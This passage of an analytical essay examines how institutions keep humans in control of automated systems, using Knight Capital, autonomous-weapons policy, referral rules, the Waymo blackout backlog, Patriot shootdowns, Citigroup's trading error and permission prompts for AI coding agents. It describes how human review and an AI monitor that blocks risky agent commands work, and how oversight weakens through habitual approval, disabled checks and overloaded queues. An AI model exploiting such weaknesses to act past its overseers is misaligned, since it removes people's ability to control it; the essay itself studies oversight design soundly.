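| $2 million for the account | Set, but not connected | After about 0.8 seconds | $0.14 million |
| Firm-wide capital limit of $200 million (invented figure) | Missing | After about 81 seconds | $14 million |

These times assume a steady pace of trading, which Knight will not have kept. The loss estimates for the smaller positions are probably too high, because Knight's own trades moved prices against it. In 37 of the stocks, the firm made more than half of all trades and the price moved by over 10%. The $2 million limit might also have stopped legitimate business, since the account held positions from several sources. Even so, the table is strong evidence for automatic limits, because a firm-wide limit a hundred times looser than the one Knight had written down would still have prevented most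 of the loss.

Knight's staff did worse than any of the connected limits in the table. They could not quickly work out where the positions came from, and in one attempted repair they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which then began to malfunction like the eighth. Knight also had no instructions for when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. It paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) announced as its first enforcement action under the rule.

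### Advance approval of weapons

An envelope for trading limits how much money a firm can lose. In weapons, limits set in advance have to work without Ghanem's main test, reversibility, because nobody can reverse a lethal strike. He accepts that systems acting on the physical world often cannot reverse their actions, and that his framework would need to treat them separately.

US policy relies heavily on decisions made beforehand. Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense reissued in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This wording does not require anyone to approve each strike. Unless an exemption applies, senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. The weapon must also complete an engagement within a time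 frame and area that fit the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. Officials thus approve the class of actions in advance, and the commander sets the target, place and duration.

Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the revised directive, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it sets requirements. It does not ban any particular weapon. Breaking Defense described a full-page flowchart of go/no-go decisions for officials to work through, and found no major new restriction on development.

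The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, by the research institute CSIS. The deadline passed in early September, and by early December there were no prominent reports of a new version. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include the software that combines sensor data and selects targets, as well as the drone that delivers the explosive. If officials approve only the drone, their approval and the limits it sets may not cover the software that selects the target.

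Advance approval is also coming under time pressure. *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* (ExecutiveGov) reports that a September 2026 memorandum on drone defences tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and asks for legal reviews of weapons within 10 days. The memorandum also makes a named owner responsible for each approval hurdle, which helps with accountability. But quick approval needs good monitoring afterwards, which some projects may lack. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (KJZZ, 2026) reports that when Congress's audit office surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment.

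International law could set limits that no single government could loosen, but states have not agreed on any specifically for autonomous weapons. In November 2026, the parties to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave a group of government experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to work on an instrument. They left open whether it will be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the parties settled on the word "develop" in the mandate because some delegations objected to "negotiate".

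The month before, 163 states had backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations. But the convention works by consensus, and the United States and Russia reportedly opposed binding rules. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Existing humanitarian law applies in the meantime.

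### The argument from a faster opponent

Some military writers think that institutions that keep human checkpoints as a safeguard will lose. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief (2026) argues that as long as a person makes the decision, the whole cycle of observing, deciding and acting runs at human speed, however much AI shortens the other steps. It says an opponent who lets machines run the entire cycle will therefore always act first.

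The piece bases its argument on cyber defence. It cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that uses it. That average fell below one year around 2021, below one month in 2025, and below both one week and one day in 2026. Its projection for 2028 is one minute. A hospital that takes three days to review a software repair would give attackers time to use the flaw before it is fixed.

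The trend is a good reason to distrust slow approval, but it does not fully support the argument. The last figure is a projection, and the figures measure the time to the first attack anywhere, which is usually on somebody else. Even a one-minute average would not make every human decision too slow, because a person can decide today that the program may install next month's urgent fixes on office workstations, provided it can remove them automatically.

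Setting limits in advance is the natural reply to the argument, because it moves the human decision earlier instead of removing it. A defender with preset limits responds at machine speed to everything within them. The Cipher Brief piece partly supports this approach. It argues that when operators cannot check what a machine proposes, responsibility lies more with the people who decided what the machine would be allowed to do, and it recommends different rules for reversible and irreversible actions.

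The reply works only for situations that somebody foresaw, and an opponent has good reason to create others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hospital's envelope covers 90% of attacks and that the technician handles a tenth of the rest in time. The hospital then answers 91% of attacks in time (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10). If attackers learn the envelope and change their methods so that half of their attacks fall outside it, the figure drops to 55% (0.50 + 0.50 × 0.10). The original argument applies in full to the attacks outside the envelope. The hospital can let the program act on situations that nobody considered, or it can accept that it will not answer some of these attacks in time.

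An unforeseen situation can also fall within the limits. Suppose a ward's terminals break down and the nurses borrow office workstations. The program isolates one of them in the middle of a medication round. The manager had allowed it to isolate office workstations, but she would have refused this one if asked. No automatic check could have caught the mistake, because the action complied with a faulty rule. Ghanem makes the same point about specifications generally, that a machine can test an action against a stated requirement, but only the people who own the requirement can decide whether it was the right one.

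The manager can still answer to the board for the rule by explaining what she knew about how wards use office computers and whether she arranged for someone to tell her when that changed. For a fifteen-minute outage, explaining the rule is probably enough, even without reasons for the individual case.

Setting limits in advance is much less satisfactory when the action is an attack. As Anews explains, the law of war requires an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. Whether harm is disproportionate depends partly on who is near the target at the time. A commander who releases an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or where and when. If she restricts it to an empty stretch of sea for ten minutes, little is left to judge once it is running. In a town, no limit on area or duration achieves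 this. Moving the decision earlier therefore works well for repetitive cases with limited and repairable harm, but poorly for lethal force among civilians.

### How limits fail

Limits go out of date because the system around them changes. Power Peg's counter worked until Knight moved it. The firm's written description of its controls also left out an entire trading desk until July 2012, nearly a year after the rule took effect, even though that desk had already had trading accidents. In one, in October 2011, the desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault without considering whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

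An expiry date helps because the permission lapses unless somebody renews it. A date alone would not have protected the medication server if someone had moved the backup the day after a renewal. The hospital also needs its change procedure to suspend the permission whenever staff alter something the limit depends on. Once a limit expires, however, the program cannot act until the owner reviews the limit.

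Many small permitted actions can add up to something that nobody would have permitted. Knight's accidental trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a limit on the size of a single trade would have let them through. The hospital's envelope has the same weakness over longer periods. Twelve isolations an hour is tolerable for one hour, but over a day it comes to 288 isolations and 72 hours of lost workstation time. If the hospital runs three programs, each with its own allowance, the totals triple. The remedy is to add hourly and daily limits on the combined total for all programs. Even a total can be too low if it omits part of the exposure, as when Knight's position limits for some of its trading groups left out orders that the market had not yet filled.

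A limit can also be so wide that it constrains nothing. An allowance of 500 isolations an hour would have no effect in a hospital with 400 office workstations. Limits tend to widen over time, because people complain when a limit stops legitimate work and nobody notices one that never takes effect. Ghanem recommends widening envelopes rather than hurrying approvals when the volume of work grows, which makes his record of who widened them more important. An owner can test a limit by simulating a fault and measuring the harm done before the limit stops it. If the busiest ordinary hour brings three isolations, an allowance of 12 an hour lets through at least nine mistaken ones before it stops the fault. She can then compare the harm from those nine with the harm a tighter limit would do by stopping legitimate work.

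The last failure was in the yearly certification that Knight's chief executive signed in March 2012. It stated that the firm had "processes" in place to comply with the rule, when it should have stated that the controls did comply. The SEC found that the wording was an accident and that he had not noticed it. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements with a similar mistake, and all of them believed the firm complied.

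Better wording would not have helped much, because the reviews behind the certificate had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. They had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned, or that the risk monitor could not stop an order. The chief executive could therefore have signed a properly worded certificate in good faith without knowing about the danger. The SEC's order was against the firm, whereas some banking regulators also hold named managers personally accountable.

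An institution can check a signatory's understanding before it relies on the signature. The hospital's board could give the manager ten situations, including a backup at an unusual hour and a ward using borrowed computers, and ask her what the program would do in each. Engineers would then run the same situations on a test network. If she predicts isolation where the program does nothing, or the reverse, she does not yet understand what she is authorising, and the hospital should limit the program to raising alarms until she does.

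## Referring selected cases to a person

The manager's envelope sends every case that involves a server to the on-call technician. Many of those cases may be easy, and each one interrupts her. Under referral, the program settles the easy cases itself and sends her only those that meet a stated test. The usual test compares expected losses, where an expected loss is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the harm it would do. The program should refer a case when

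machine's expected loss > person's expected loss + cost of referral.

Referring a case takes the reviewer's time, and the delay may do harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a wrong decision about a server causes 10 hours of disrupted work on the wards. The technician is wrong in one case in 20, so her expected loss is half an hour, and interrupting her and waiting for her adds the equivalent of another hour. Referral therefore loses 1.5 hours on average, so the program should refer any case in which its own chance of error is above 15%. At 10%, the technician would still decide better on average, but her decision would save only half an hour, less than the hour lost to the interruption and delay.

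### From the reject option to learning to defer

The rule goes back to C. K. Chow's 1970 paper *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, which is about machines that recognise patterns such as printed characters. Chow let the machine reject a pattern instead of classifying it. If a rejection is a tenth as bad as an error, the machine should reject any character whose most likely reading has a probability below 90%. Raising that threshold reduces errors but increases rejections.

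Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every rejection, whoever handles the case next. David Madras and colleagues changed this in 2018, as did Mozannar and Sontag in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020). Their systems simultaneously learn to make predictions and to choose which cases to hand over, using past cases that include the expert's own decisions. Such a system could learn that the hospital's technician easily recognises a backup job but does no better than the program with unfamiliar network traffic. It would then refer a possible backup to the technician even when the program is fairly sure what it is, and leave unfamiliar traffic to the program even when the program is unsure.

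Most of this research leaves out the reviewer's workload. According to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026), it typically studies one model and one human, with a referral rule learned from stored data before the system runs. In that paper's method, the system learns during operation how good each agent is at each kind of case, and assigns cases within each agent's long-run capacity.

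Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, also account for the queue of cases waiting for experts. In their model, a language model answers each query, and the system either releases the answer or refers the query to experts based on a confidence level, such as how many of several generated answers agree. The cost of referral includes the extra time that later cases must wait, so the chance of error needed to justify a referral rises with the backlog. If five waiting cases raise the hospital's cost of referral from one hour to four, the program should refer only cases with a chance of error above 45%. It would refer a case with a 30% chance of error on a quiet night but not on a busy one.

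In tests on mathematics and medical questions, accounting for the queue reduced costs when experts worked slowly enough for a queue to form. But Saketos and colleagues assume that experts are always right and that queries arrive independently. If one attack both fills the technician's queue and makes the program less reliable, a rule based only on the backlog will reduce human oversight just as errors become more common.

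Referral also divides responsibility. The technician can answer for the cases she settles, but whoever chose the threshold must answer for the cases the program kept.

### Why confidence is a poor trigger

The referral rule depends on the program's true chance of error, which the program can only estimate. When the program mistook the backup job for ransomware, its confidence may well have been 99%. At that confidence, the expected loss would have been six minutes of ward work, so the case would not have been referred to a person. Checking whether the program gives the same answer repeatedly is also weak protection, because it may make the same mistake each time.

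The estimate may stay wrong even after the system is in use. Saketos and colleagues point out that a system learns whether an answer was right only if an expert reviews it. Suppose the program is right in 80% of the cases it rates "high confidence", and the hospital wants cases referred when accuracy is below 90%. There is a 33% chance that the first five reviewed cases are all right, which would make the measured accuracy 100%. The program would then stop referring such cases, and nobody would discover that one in five is wrong.

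Saketos and colleagues avoid this problem by using the lowest accuracy that is reasonably compatible with the results so far. For a run of 50,000 queries, their formula gives a lower bound of only 7% after five correct answers out of five. The bound passes 90% after 126 correct answers in a row, and checking that many would take a lot of expert time for one confidence level. A hospital could instead send the technician a small random sample of high-confidence cases indefinitely, which would also show her when a previously reliable program has become unreliable.

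Even a well-tested threshold becomes unreliable on unusual days. Suppose that out of every 100 alerts the program rates as 95% certain, 95 come from malware and five from odd but legitimate file changes. In a week when the hospital moves its records to new storage, these legitimate changes become 20 times as common. The program now raises 100 false alerts for every 95 real ones, so it is right only 49% of the time, but the technician's screen still shows 95% confidence.

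AI agents that decide when to ask a person have the same weakness, and it can affect many steps. An agent that misreads an instruction at step two may carry out the next 30 steps without registering any uncertainty. Asking more readily interrupts people more often. If an agent has a 2% chance of sending a request at each step, 64% of its 50-step tasks will interrupt somebody at least once.

Institutions should therefore add triggers that do not depend on the machine's confidence. For example, a payment agent could refer a payment to a person whenever the recipient's bank account is new, and the hospital's program could do the same whenever an isolation coincides with a scheduled backup. A sudden rise in similar cases is also a useful trigger, since it can show that the day is unusual before anyone knows why.

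### The queue as part of the design

Ten reviewers who need 30 seconds per case can clear 20 cases a minute. They can keep up with 12 requests a minute, but at 24 the backlog grows by four a minute. After half an hour, 120 cases are waiting and a new one waits six minutes. Well before that point, new requests would be passing the technician's 100-second deadline before anyone opened them. If demand drops back to 12 after the half-hour, the team clears the backlog at eight a minute, which takes another 15 minutes.

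Delays begin below full capacity because requests arrive at uneven intervals. The table uses Erlang's formula, which engineers developed for telephone exchanges. It assumes that requests arrive independently and that handling times vary randomly around 30 seconds.

| Requests per minute | Share of capacity | Requests that have to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 60% | 10% | Under 1 second |
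| 18 | 90% | 67% | 20 seconds |
| 19 | 95% | 83% | 50 seconds |
| 24 | 120% | Nearly all | Keeps growing; 6 minutes after half an hour |

An increase from 18 to 19 requests a minute more than doubles the average wait. A team whose members are always busy looks efficient but has almost no spare capacity for an unusually busy hour. Pressure to clear a backlog may also lead reviewers to approve cases without reading them.

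### The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025

During a power failure in San Francisco, Waymo's fleet of driverless taxis needed answers from people all at once. The failure began with a fire at a substation and affected about 130,000 customers at its peak, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). Traffic signals went dark across nearly a third of the city.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but in some cases a car sends a request to a remote assistance worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits for an answer. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a "concentrated spike" in these requests created a backlog, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a Waymo blog post from three days later.

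In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

The cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. After over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo noted that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, later wrote of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently confusing stops with cars.

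The city's records show trouble starting earlier and lasting longer. The *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) list 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. At 2:20 p.m., firefighters arriving at the burning substation had to move a Waymo car that was blocking traffic. Another car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. Most reports came in between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service.

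The substation incident happened more than two hours before the surge Waymo describes, so the backlog may not explain everything. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that some experts at first suspected the cars had lost their mobile connection. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, speculated that poor methods of sorting and assigning requests could have made delays compound. He also noticed robotaxis blocking one another, which would have forced workers to free them in a particular order.

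A rough calculation suggests that the team could have handled the average workload. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts about 70 remote assistance workers on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for 3,000 cars. If as many were working in December, and each of the 7,000 crossings produced one request in the five hours before the suspension, each worker would have received an average of one request every three minutes. At 30 seconds per request, they would have spent only a sixth of their time answering. The requests probably came in much tighter bunches, took much longer to answer or reached only part of the team.

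Outsiders cannot tell which, because Waymo and six other companies refused to disclose how often remote workers assist their cars, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office. The report also describes a federal investigation that found a Waymo car had passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. The person's expected loss in the referral rule is therefore above zero.

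Waymo's referrals also return only part of the authority over a decision. The company describes the workers' answers as advice that the car may use or reject. During the blackout, a car that had sent a request would not move without an answer, but the person who answered could not be sure the car would follow it.

### What Waymo changed and what officials asked for

Waymo now has an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. The company said it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its fleet was smaller. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and described a new system for ranking problems by urgency, according to SFCTA, but declined to give the ratio of remote workers to cars.

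San Francisco's agencies asked the California Public Utilities Commission to require companies to write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets, test the plans in joint exercises with the city, and share data on where and for how long cars stop. Waymo said the blackout raised no safety issue for the Commission's current rulemaking. The Commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), which a commissioner proposed in September, covers exemptions, permits and airports and has no section on emergency planning.

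The state's motor vehicle department went further in April, adopting the rules summarised in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's message, and the department may limit the size of a fleet. Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) reports that in July the federal road safety regulator wrote to developers about "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders.

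The most relevant measure is California's SB 1246, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026 and which takes effect in July 2028. It requires robotaxi companies to have enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions that could run at once, and enough staff to respond to every request immediately unless a wider telecommunications failure cuts off the cars (GovBuddy, *SB 1246*, 2026). The law also adds penalties for cars that block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, 2026).

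Each company works out the largest number of requests to plan for through its own hazard analysis and capacity planning. This is a weak point because a company that treats requests as independent will plan for far too few. Suppose each of 800 cars has a 1% chance of needing help in any minute. The fleet then sends eight requests a minute on average, and if the requests are independent, more than 20 arrive in fewer than one minute in 10,000. Ten reviewers who can each clear two requests a minute seem ample. But if a blackout raises each car's chance to 10%, the fleet sends an average of 80 requests a minute, four times what the reviewers can clear. Planners should therefore estimate how many requests would come from each event that could affect many machines at once.

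### Remedies for a surge

The four main remedies affect a queue in different ways. The comparison below uses the earlier example of ten reviewers facing 24 requests a minute and assumes that 20 of every 24 requests have the same cause. Each remedy begins after ten minutes, when 40 cases are waiting.

| Remedy | Effect on the queue | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 cases waiting after half an hour | |
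| Five reserve reviewers | Backlog gone in about seven minutes | Costly on ordinary days |
| Priority by harm | Still 120 waiting, but the least urgent ones | Somebody must know which cases are urgent |
| One ruling for all cases with the shared cause | Backlog gone in under a minute | A mistake affects every case |
| Safer fallback action | Still 120 waiting, each doing less harm | A safe option may not exist |

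Keeping reserve staff allows a person to judge each case during a surge, but 80 requests a minute would need at least 40 reviewers. Sharing a team between cities helps during a local blackout, because the other cities have their usual number of requests. It helps much less when a faulty software update reaches every car.

Ranking cases by harm requires information that the machine may lack. A stationary car may be unable to detect that the vehicle behind it is an ambulance on an urgent call. The dispatchers knew this, but they were on hold. A hotline for outsiders therefore needs its own staff, so that callers can get through during the surge they are reporting.

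A single ruling is the fastest remedy when cases are alike. A named person might decide that, within a marked area and until 9 p.m., cars may cross dark traffic signals without confirmation. Such a ruling works like a pre-set limit, except that it is written during the emergency, and it makes it clearer who is responsible than hundreds of hurried answers would. But it removes the check from the few intersections where something else is wrong, such as a fire hose across the road. The ruling should expire automatically, exclude cases with any second warning sign, and leave reviewers free to examine a sample. Waymo's regional marking resembles such a ruling, though the company's filing does not name the office that decides when to apply the marking.

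Safer fallback actions reduce the harm of waiting, even when the queue is long. Smith has argued for a minimum standard for the condition a driverless car must reach when it cannot continue. In his view, a car that pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in a lower category of automation than one that keeps moving safely or reaches a safe stop. A safer fallback works best if the car uses it before entering an intersection, so the designer has to build it in beforehand.

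Fallback should come first, since it protects people during the minutes before anyone recognises a surge. A ruling can follow once a reviewer sees that the cases share a cause, which is difficult if each reviewer sees one case at a time. Suppose a rescheduled backup causes the hospital's program to flag 60 servers. The program could make them all read-only and send the technician one message listing them with the backup job they have in common. She would then answer one question instead of 60 and could still pick out the server that had no backup scheduled.

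## Approval and veto before an action is carried out

When a case reaches the hospital's technician, the program has already chosen an action and is waiting to carry it out. The hospital has to decide what happens if she doesn't respond. With an approval gate, the program does not act until a person approves, whereas with a veto window, it acts after a fixed period unless a person objects. The hospital's 100-second deadline created a veto window, because the program isolated the server if the technician did not answer.

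Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank's ten-level scale of automation, published in 1978, puts approval and veto at adjacent levels. At level 5, the computer carries out the action it has chosen if a person approves. At level 6, it gives the person a limited time to veto the action before it acts. At level 7, it acts and then informs the person. A level 6 system is level 7 in practice if the veto window is too short for anyone to use.

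An approval gate can delay an action indefinitely. The hospital's veto window limits the delay to 100 seconds, but every action waits the full 100 seconds unless the technician can approve it sooner.

The designs also leave different evidence about who owns the decision. A yes at a gate has a name and a time attached, although the record does not show whether the person looked at the case. Silence in a veto window could mean that the technician agreed, missed the alert or had no signal. The hospital should therefore log whether she opened the alert, and treat an action that follows an unopened alert as belonging to whoever chose the window and its default. (Whether it is fair to blame someone for a hurried yes is a separate problem.)

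### What a veto window is worth

Compared with letting the machine act at once, the average value of a veto window per action is

The expected benefit of having a person approve or veto each action before it is carried out is the machine's error rate, multiplied by the chance that the person catches an error and by the loss avoided when they do. Two losses are subtracted from this to give the net benefit. The first is the rate of correct actions, multiplied by the chance that the person wrongly vetoes one and by the benefit lost as a result. The second is the loss caused by delay.

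Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program is wrong in one action in 200, that each error costs 10,000, and that each correct action brings a benefit of 100. The reviewer catches 20% of the errors and wrongly vetoes 1% of the correct actions. Before the cost of delay, the window is worth

0.005 × 0.20 × 10,000 − 0.995 × 0.01 × 100 = 10 − 0.995 ≈ 9.0 per action.

In 1,000 actions, the reviewer vetoes one of the five errors and about ten correct actions. Ten of her 11 vetoes are therefore mistakes, yet the window saves about 9,000. A manager who judged her by how often her vetoes were right would probably abolish a useful safeguard.

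The value falls quickly if she becomes less attentive or less discriminating.

| Errors caught | Correct actions vetoed | Value per action before delay |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 9.0 |
| 10% | 1% | 4.0 |
| 2% | 1% | 0.005 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.05 |
| 1% | 1% | −0.5 |

If habit leads her to catch only 2% of errors, the window has almost no benefit, and any delay makes it do more harm than good. Frequent wrongful vetoes have nearly the same effect, even if she still catches a fifth of the errors. The last row is for someone who vetoes one action in 100 at random.

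Review delays all 1,000 actions so that the reviewer can stop one error. If each second of delay reduces the value of an action by 0.1, a 90-second window cancels the entire gain of 9.0.

The same figures help to choose between a veto window and an approval gate. Acting alone, the program gains 99.5 per action on average and loses 50 through errors, for a net gain of 49.5. With a gate, that net gain is lost whenever nobody answers. If one request in ten goes unanswered and delay does no harm, a veto window is worth about 8.1 per action and a gate about 3.2. But if each error caused a loss of more than 19,900, the program would do more harm than good on its own, and an unanswered request should then be treated as a refusal.

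The default should therefore be whichever outcome is better if nobody reviews the action. But the average outcome can be a misleading guide. A hospital might reasonably require approval for an action that is beneficial on average but could cause irreparable harm in a single case.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Time to think does not help even a trained person who has nothing to check, which may explain the low catch rate of 20%. Early in the Iraq war in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with long experience of the system, attributes both incidents to a complex mix of human and machine failures.

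The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*. The battery's computer classified it as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the battery crew fired, killing both airmen. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage, according to the board of inquiry's findings as posted in *Gulf Tornado BOI Published (Merged)*, a thread on a pilots' forum.

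The crew had little to check the computer's classification against. The Tornado carried equipment that should have identified it as friendly, but FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the equipment had probably lost power, though it seemed to the airmen to be working. Vital parts of the battery's communications system were still on their way to the Gulf, which restricted the battery to what FlightGlobal called "autonomous mode". The term seems to refer to the missing links with other units, since the crew still decided whether to fire. They followed a strict computerised procedure for identifying targets, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. The missing friendly signal was consistent with the computer's classification, and the crew presumably could not ask another unit whose aircraft it was.

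Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado. The board thought the computer would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But the army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The crew was in effect working at an approval gate, because a delay would have prevented the launch, and the training favoured quick approval. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, which compares Patriot with the US Navy's Aegis system, treats the case as an example of bias that comes from an organisation's policies and procedures.

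Trusting the system was also riskier than it would have been in another war, because aircraft far outnumbered missiles. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, citing a Defense Science Board task force, reports that the first 30 days saw 41,000 aircraft sorties and nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot batteries might have been expected to counter. If the computer had recognised all nine missiles and mistaken only one sortie in 1,000 for a missile, it would have made 41 false classifications, and more than four-fifths of the objects it classified as missiles would have been aircraft.

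The official findings attribute most of the fault to decisions made before the engagement. The British minister's statement in Hansard (2004) gives misidentification under the battery's self-defence rules as the immediate cause and the wide criteria for classifying missiles as one of several contributory factors. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter, given what was known about Iraq's weapons. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found the crew had followed procedure and had not been negligent, and that nobody faced charges or discipline. If the crew did what the rules and training required, the decisions that most need explaining are those of the people who wrote the rules and the criteria.

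In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), ARI proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with exceptions for time-critical defensive systems. A legal minimum would stop the decision window from shrinking to nothing, and ARI is right that an operator with no time to think can only rubber-stamp. But the Patriot crew had about 12 times as long, and five seconds is rarely enough to find out whether the machine is wrong.

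### Citigroup's London trading error

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London securities firm meant to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units. The order system prepared to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. The trader had plenty to check before the order went ahead but dismissed it. The confirmation step was an approval gate, although it reversed the hospital's arrangement because a person made the original mistake and the software asked for confirmation.

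Two regulators fined the firm a total of about £61.6 million in May 2024 and published accounts of the incident. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises conduct in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises the soundness of banks and large investment firms. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a single pop-up listed 711 warnings and displayed 18 at a time. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 of the 711 were hard blocks, which the trader could not override, and the rest were soft warnings, which the trader could.

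| Control | Could the trader dismiss it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 646 soft warnings | Yes, with one click | The trader overrode them all without scrolling down |
| Limits of $2 billion and 200 million shares per stock | No | They stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion |
| Final confirmation showing about $196 billion | Yes | The trader clicked "OK" |
| Automatic checks in the trading system | No | They rejected 7 orders and suspended 242 more |
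| Limit on the total value of the basket | Missing in London | It would have cancelled everything |

The trader would have needed about 24 minutes to read the warnings at two seconds a line. The pop-up only let the trader override all the soft warnings or cancel the whole basket. One warning concerned the basket's total value, but it was at the bottom of the list and showed only that the value could not be found because market data was missing.

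The missing data also spoiled the check the trader did make. One field on the screen normally multiplied the number of units by the index price, which was about $7,684. Without the price, the system used −1 and displayed −58 million. The trader expected to see 58 million and carried on, although other fields on the same screen displayed the correct total. A reviewer's check adds little if it relies on a data feed that has failed.

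Better wording alone might not have prevented the error, since the final box displayed a total more than 3,000 times too large and the trader still accepted it. A hard block on the basket would have worked. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and its limit in 2022 was $4 billion. The London desk's limit of $2 billion per stock was much weaker, because 349 orders just below it could add up to almost $700 billion.

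The trader noticed an unexpected position in a separate risk system and cancelled the order 14 minutes after it started trading. By then the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and it lost $48 million. Two teams that were supposed to monitor trading had not warned the trader. One was covering for colleagues on leave and did not escalate 284 alerts about large orders. The other team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders, and the team sent its first e-mail 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order.

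Within two weeks, Citigroup gave London a $4 billion basket limit and cut the limit per stock to $250 million. It could also have required a second person to release any basket above a certain size. This would have caused some delay, and it would have added an independent check of the number only if the second person did not assume that the first had checked it.

### Permission prompts for AI agents

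AI agents put millions of people in the trader's position of having to confirm a stream of requests. A coding agent may ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of these prompts. By August 2026, the company put the figure at 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

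People who review requests carefully can also have a high approval rate. If one request in 200 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of them. Other figures from Anthropic make habit a more likely explanation. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. A plan is easier to judge than a single command, although users may also reject a plan because they want something different, not because they see a danger. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

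Better evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which they did not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If the other numbers in the veto formula stayed the same, that decline would cut the value of a review from 7.5 to 1.5 per action.

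Anthropic has replaced most of these prompts with an automatic check called auto mode. It has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on the company's individual and team plans since 14 August 2026. The agent can read files, and edit those inside the project, without a check. For riskier actions, a separate AI model compares the proposed command with what the user has asked for and blocks it if it looks destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems. The model doesn't see the agent's explanations, so they can't influence its decision. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking for approval.

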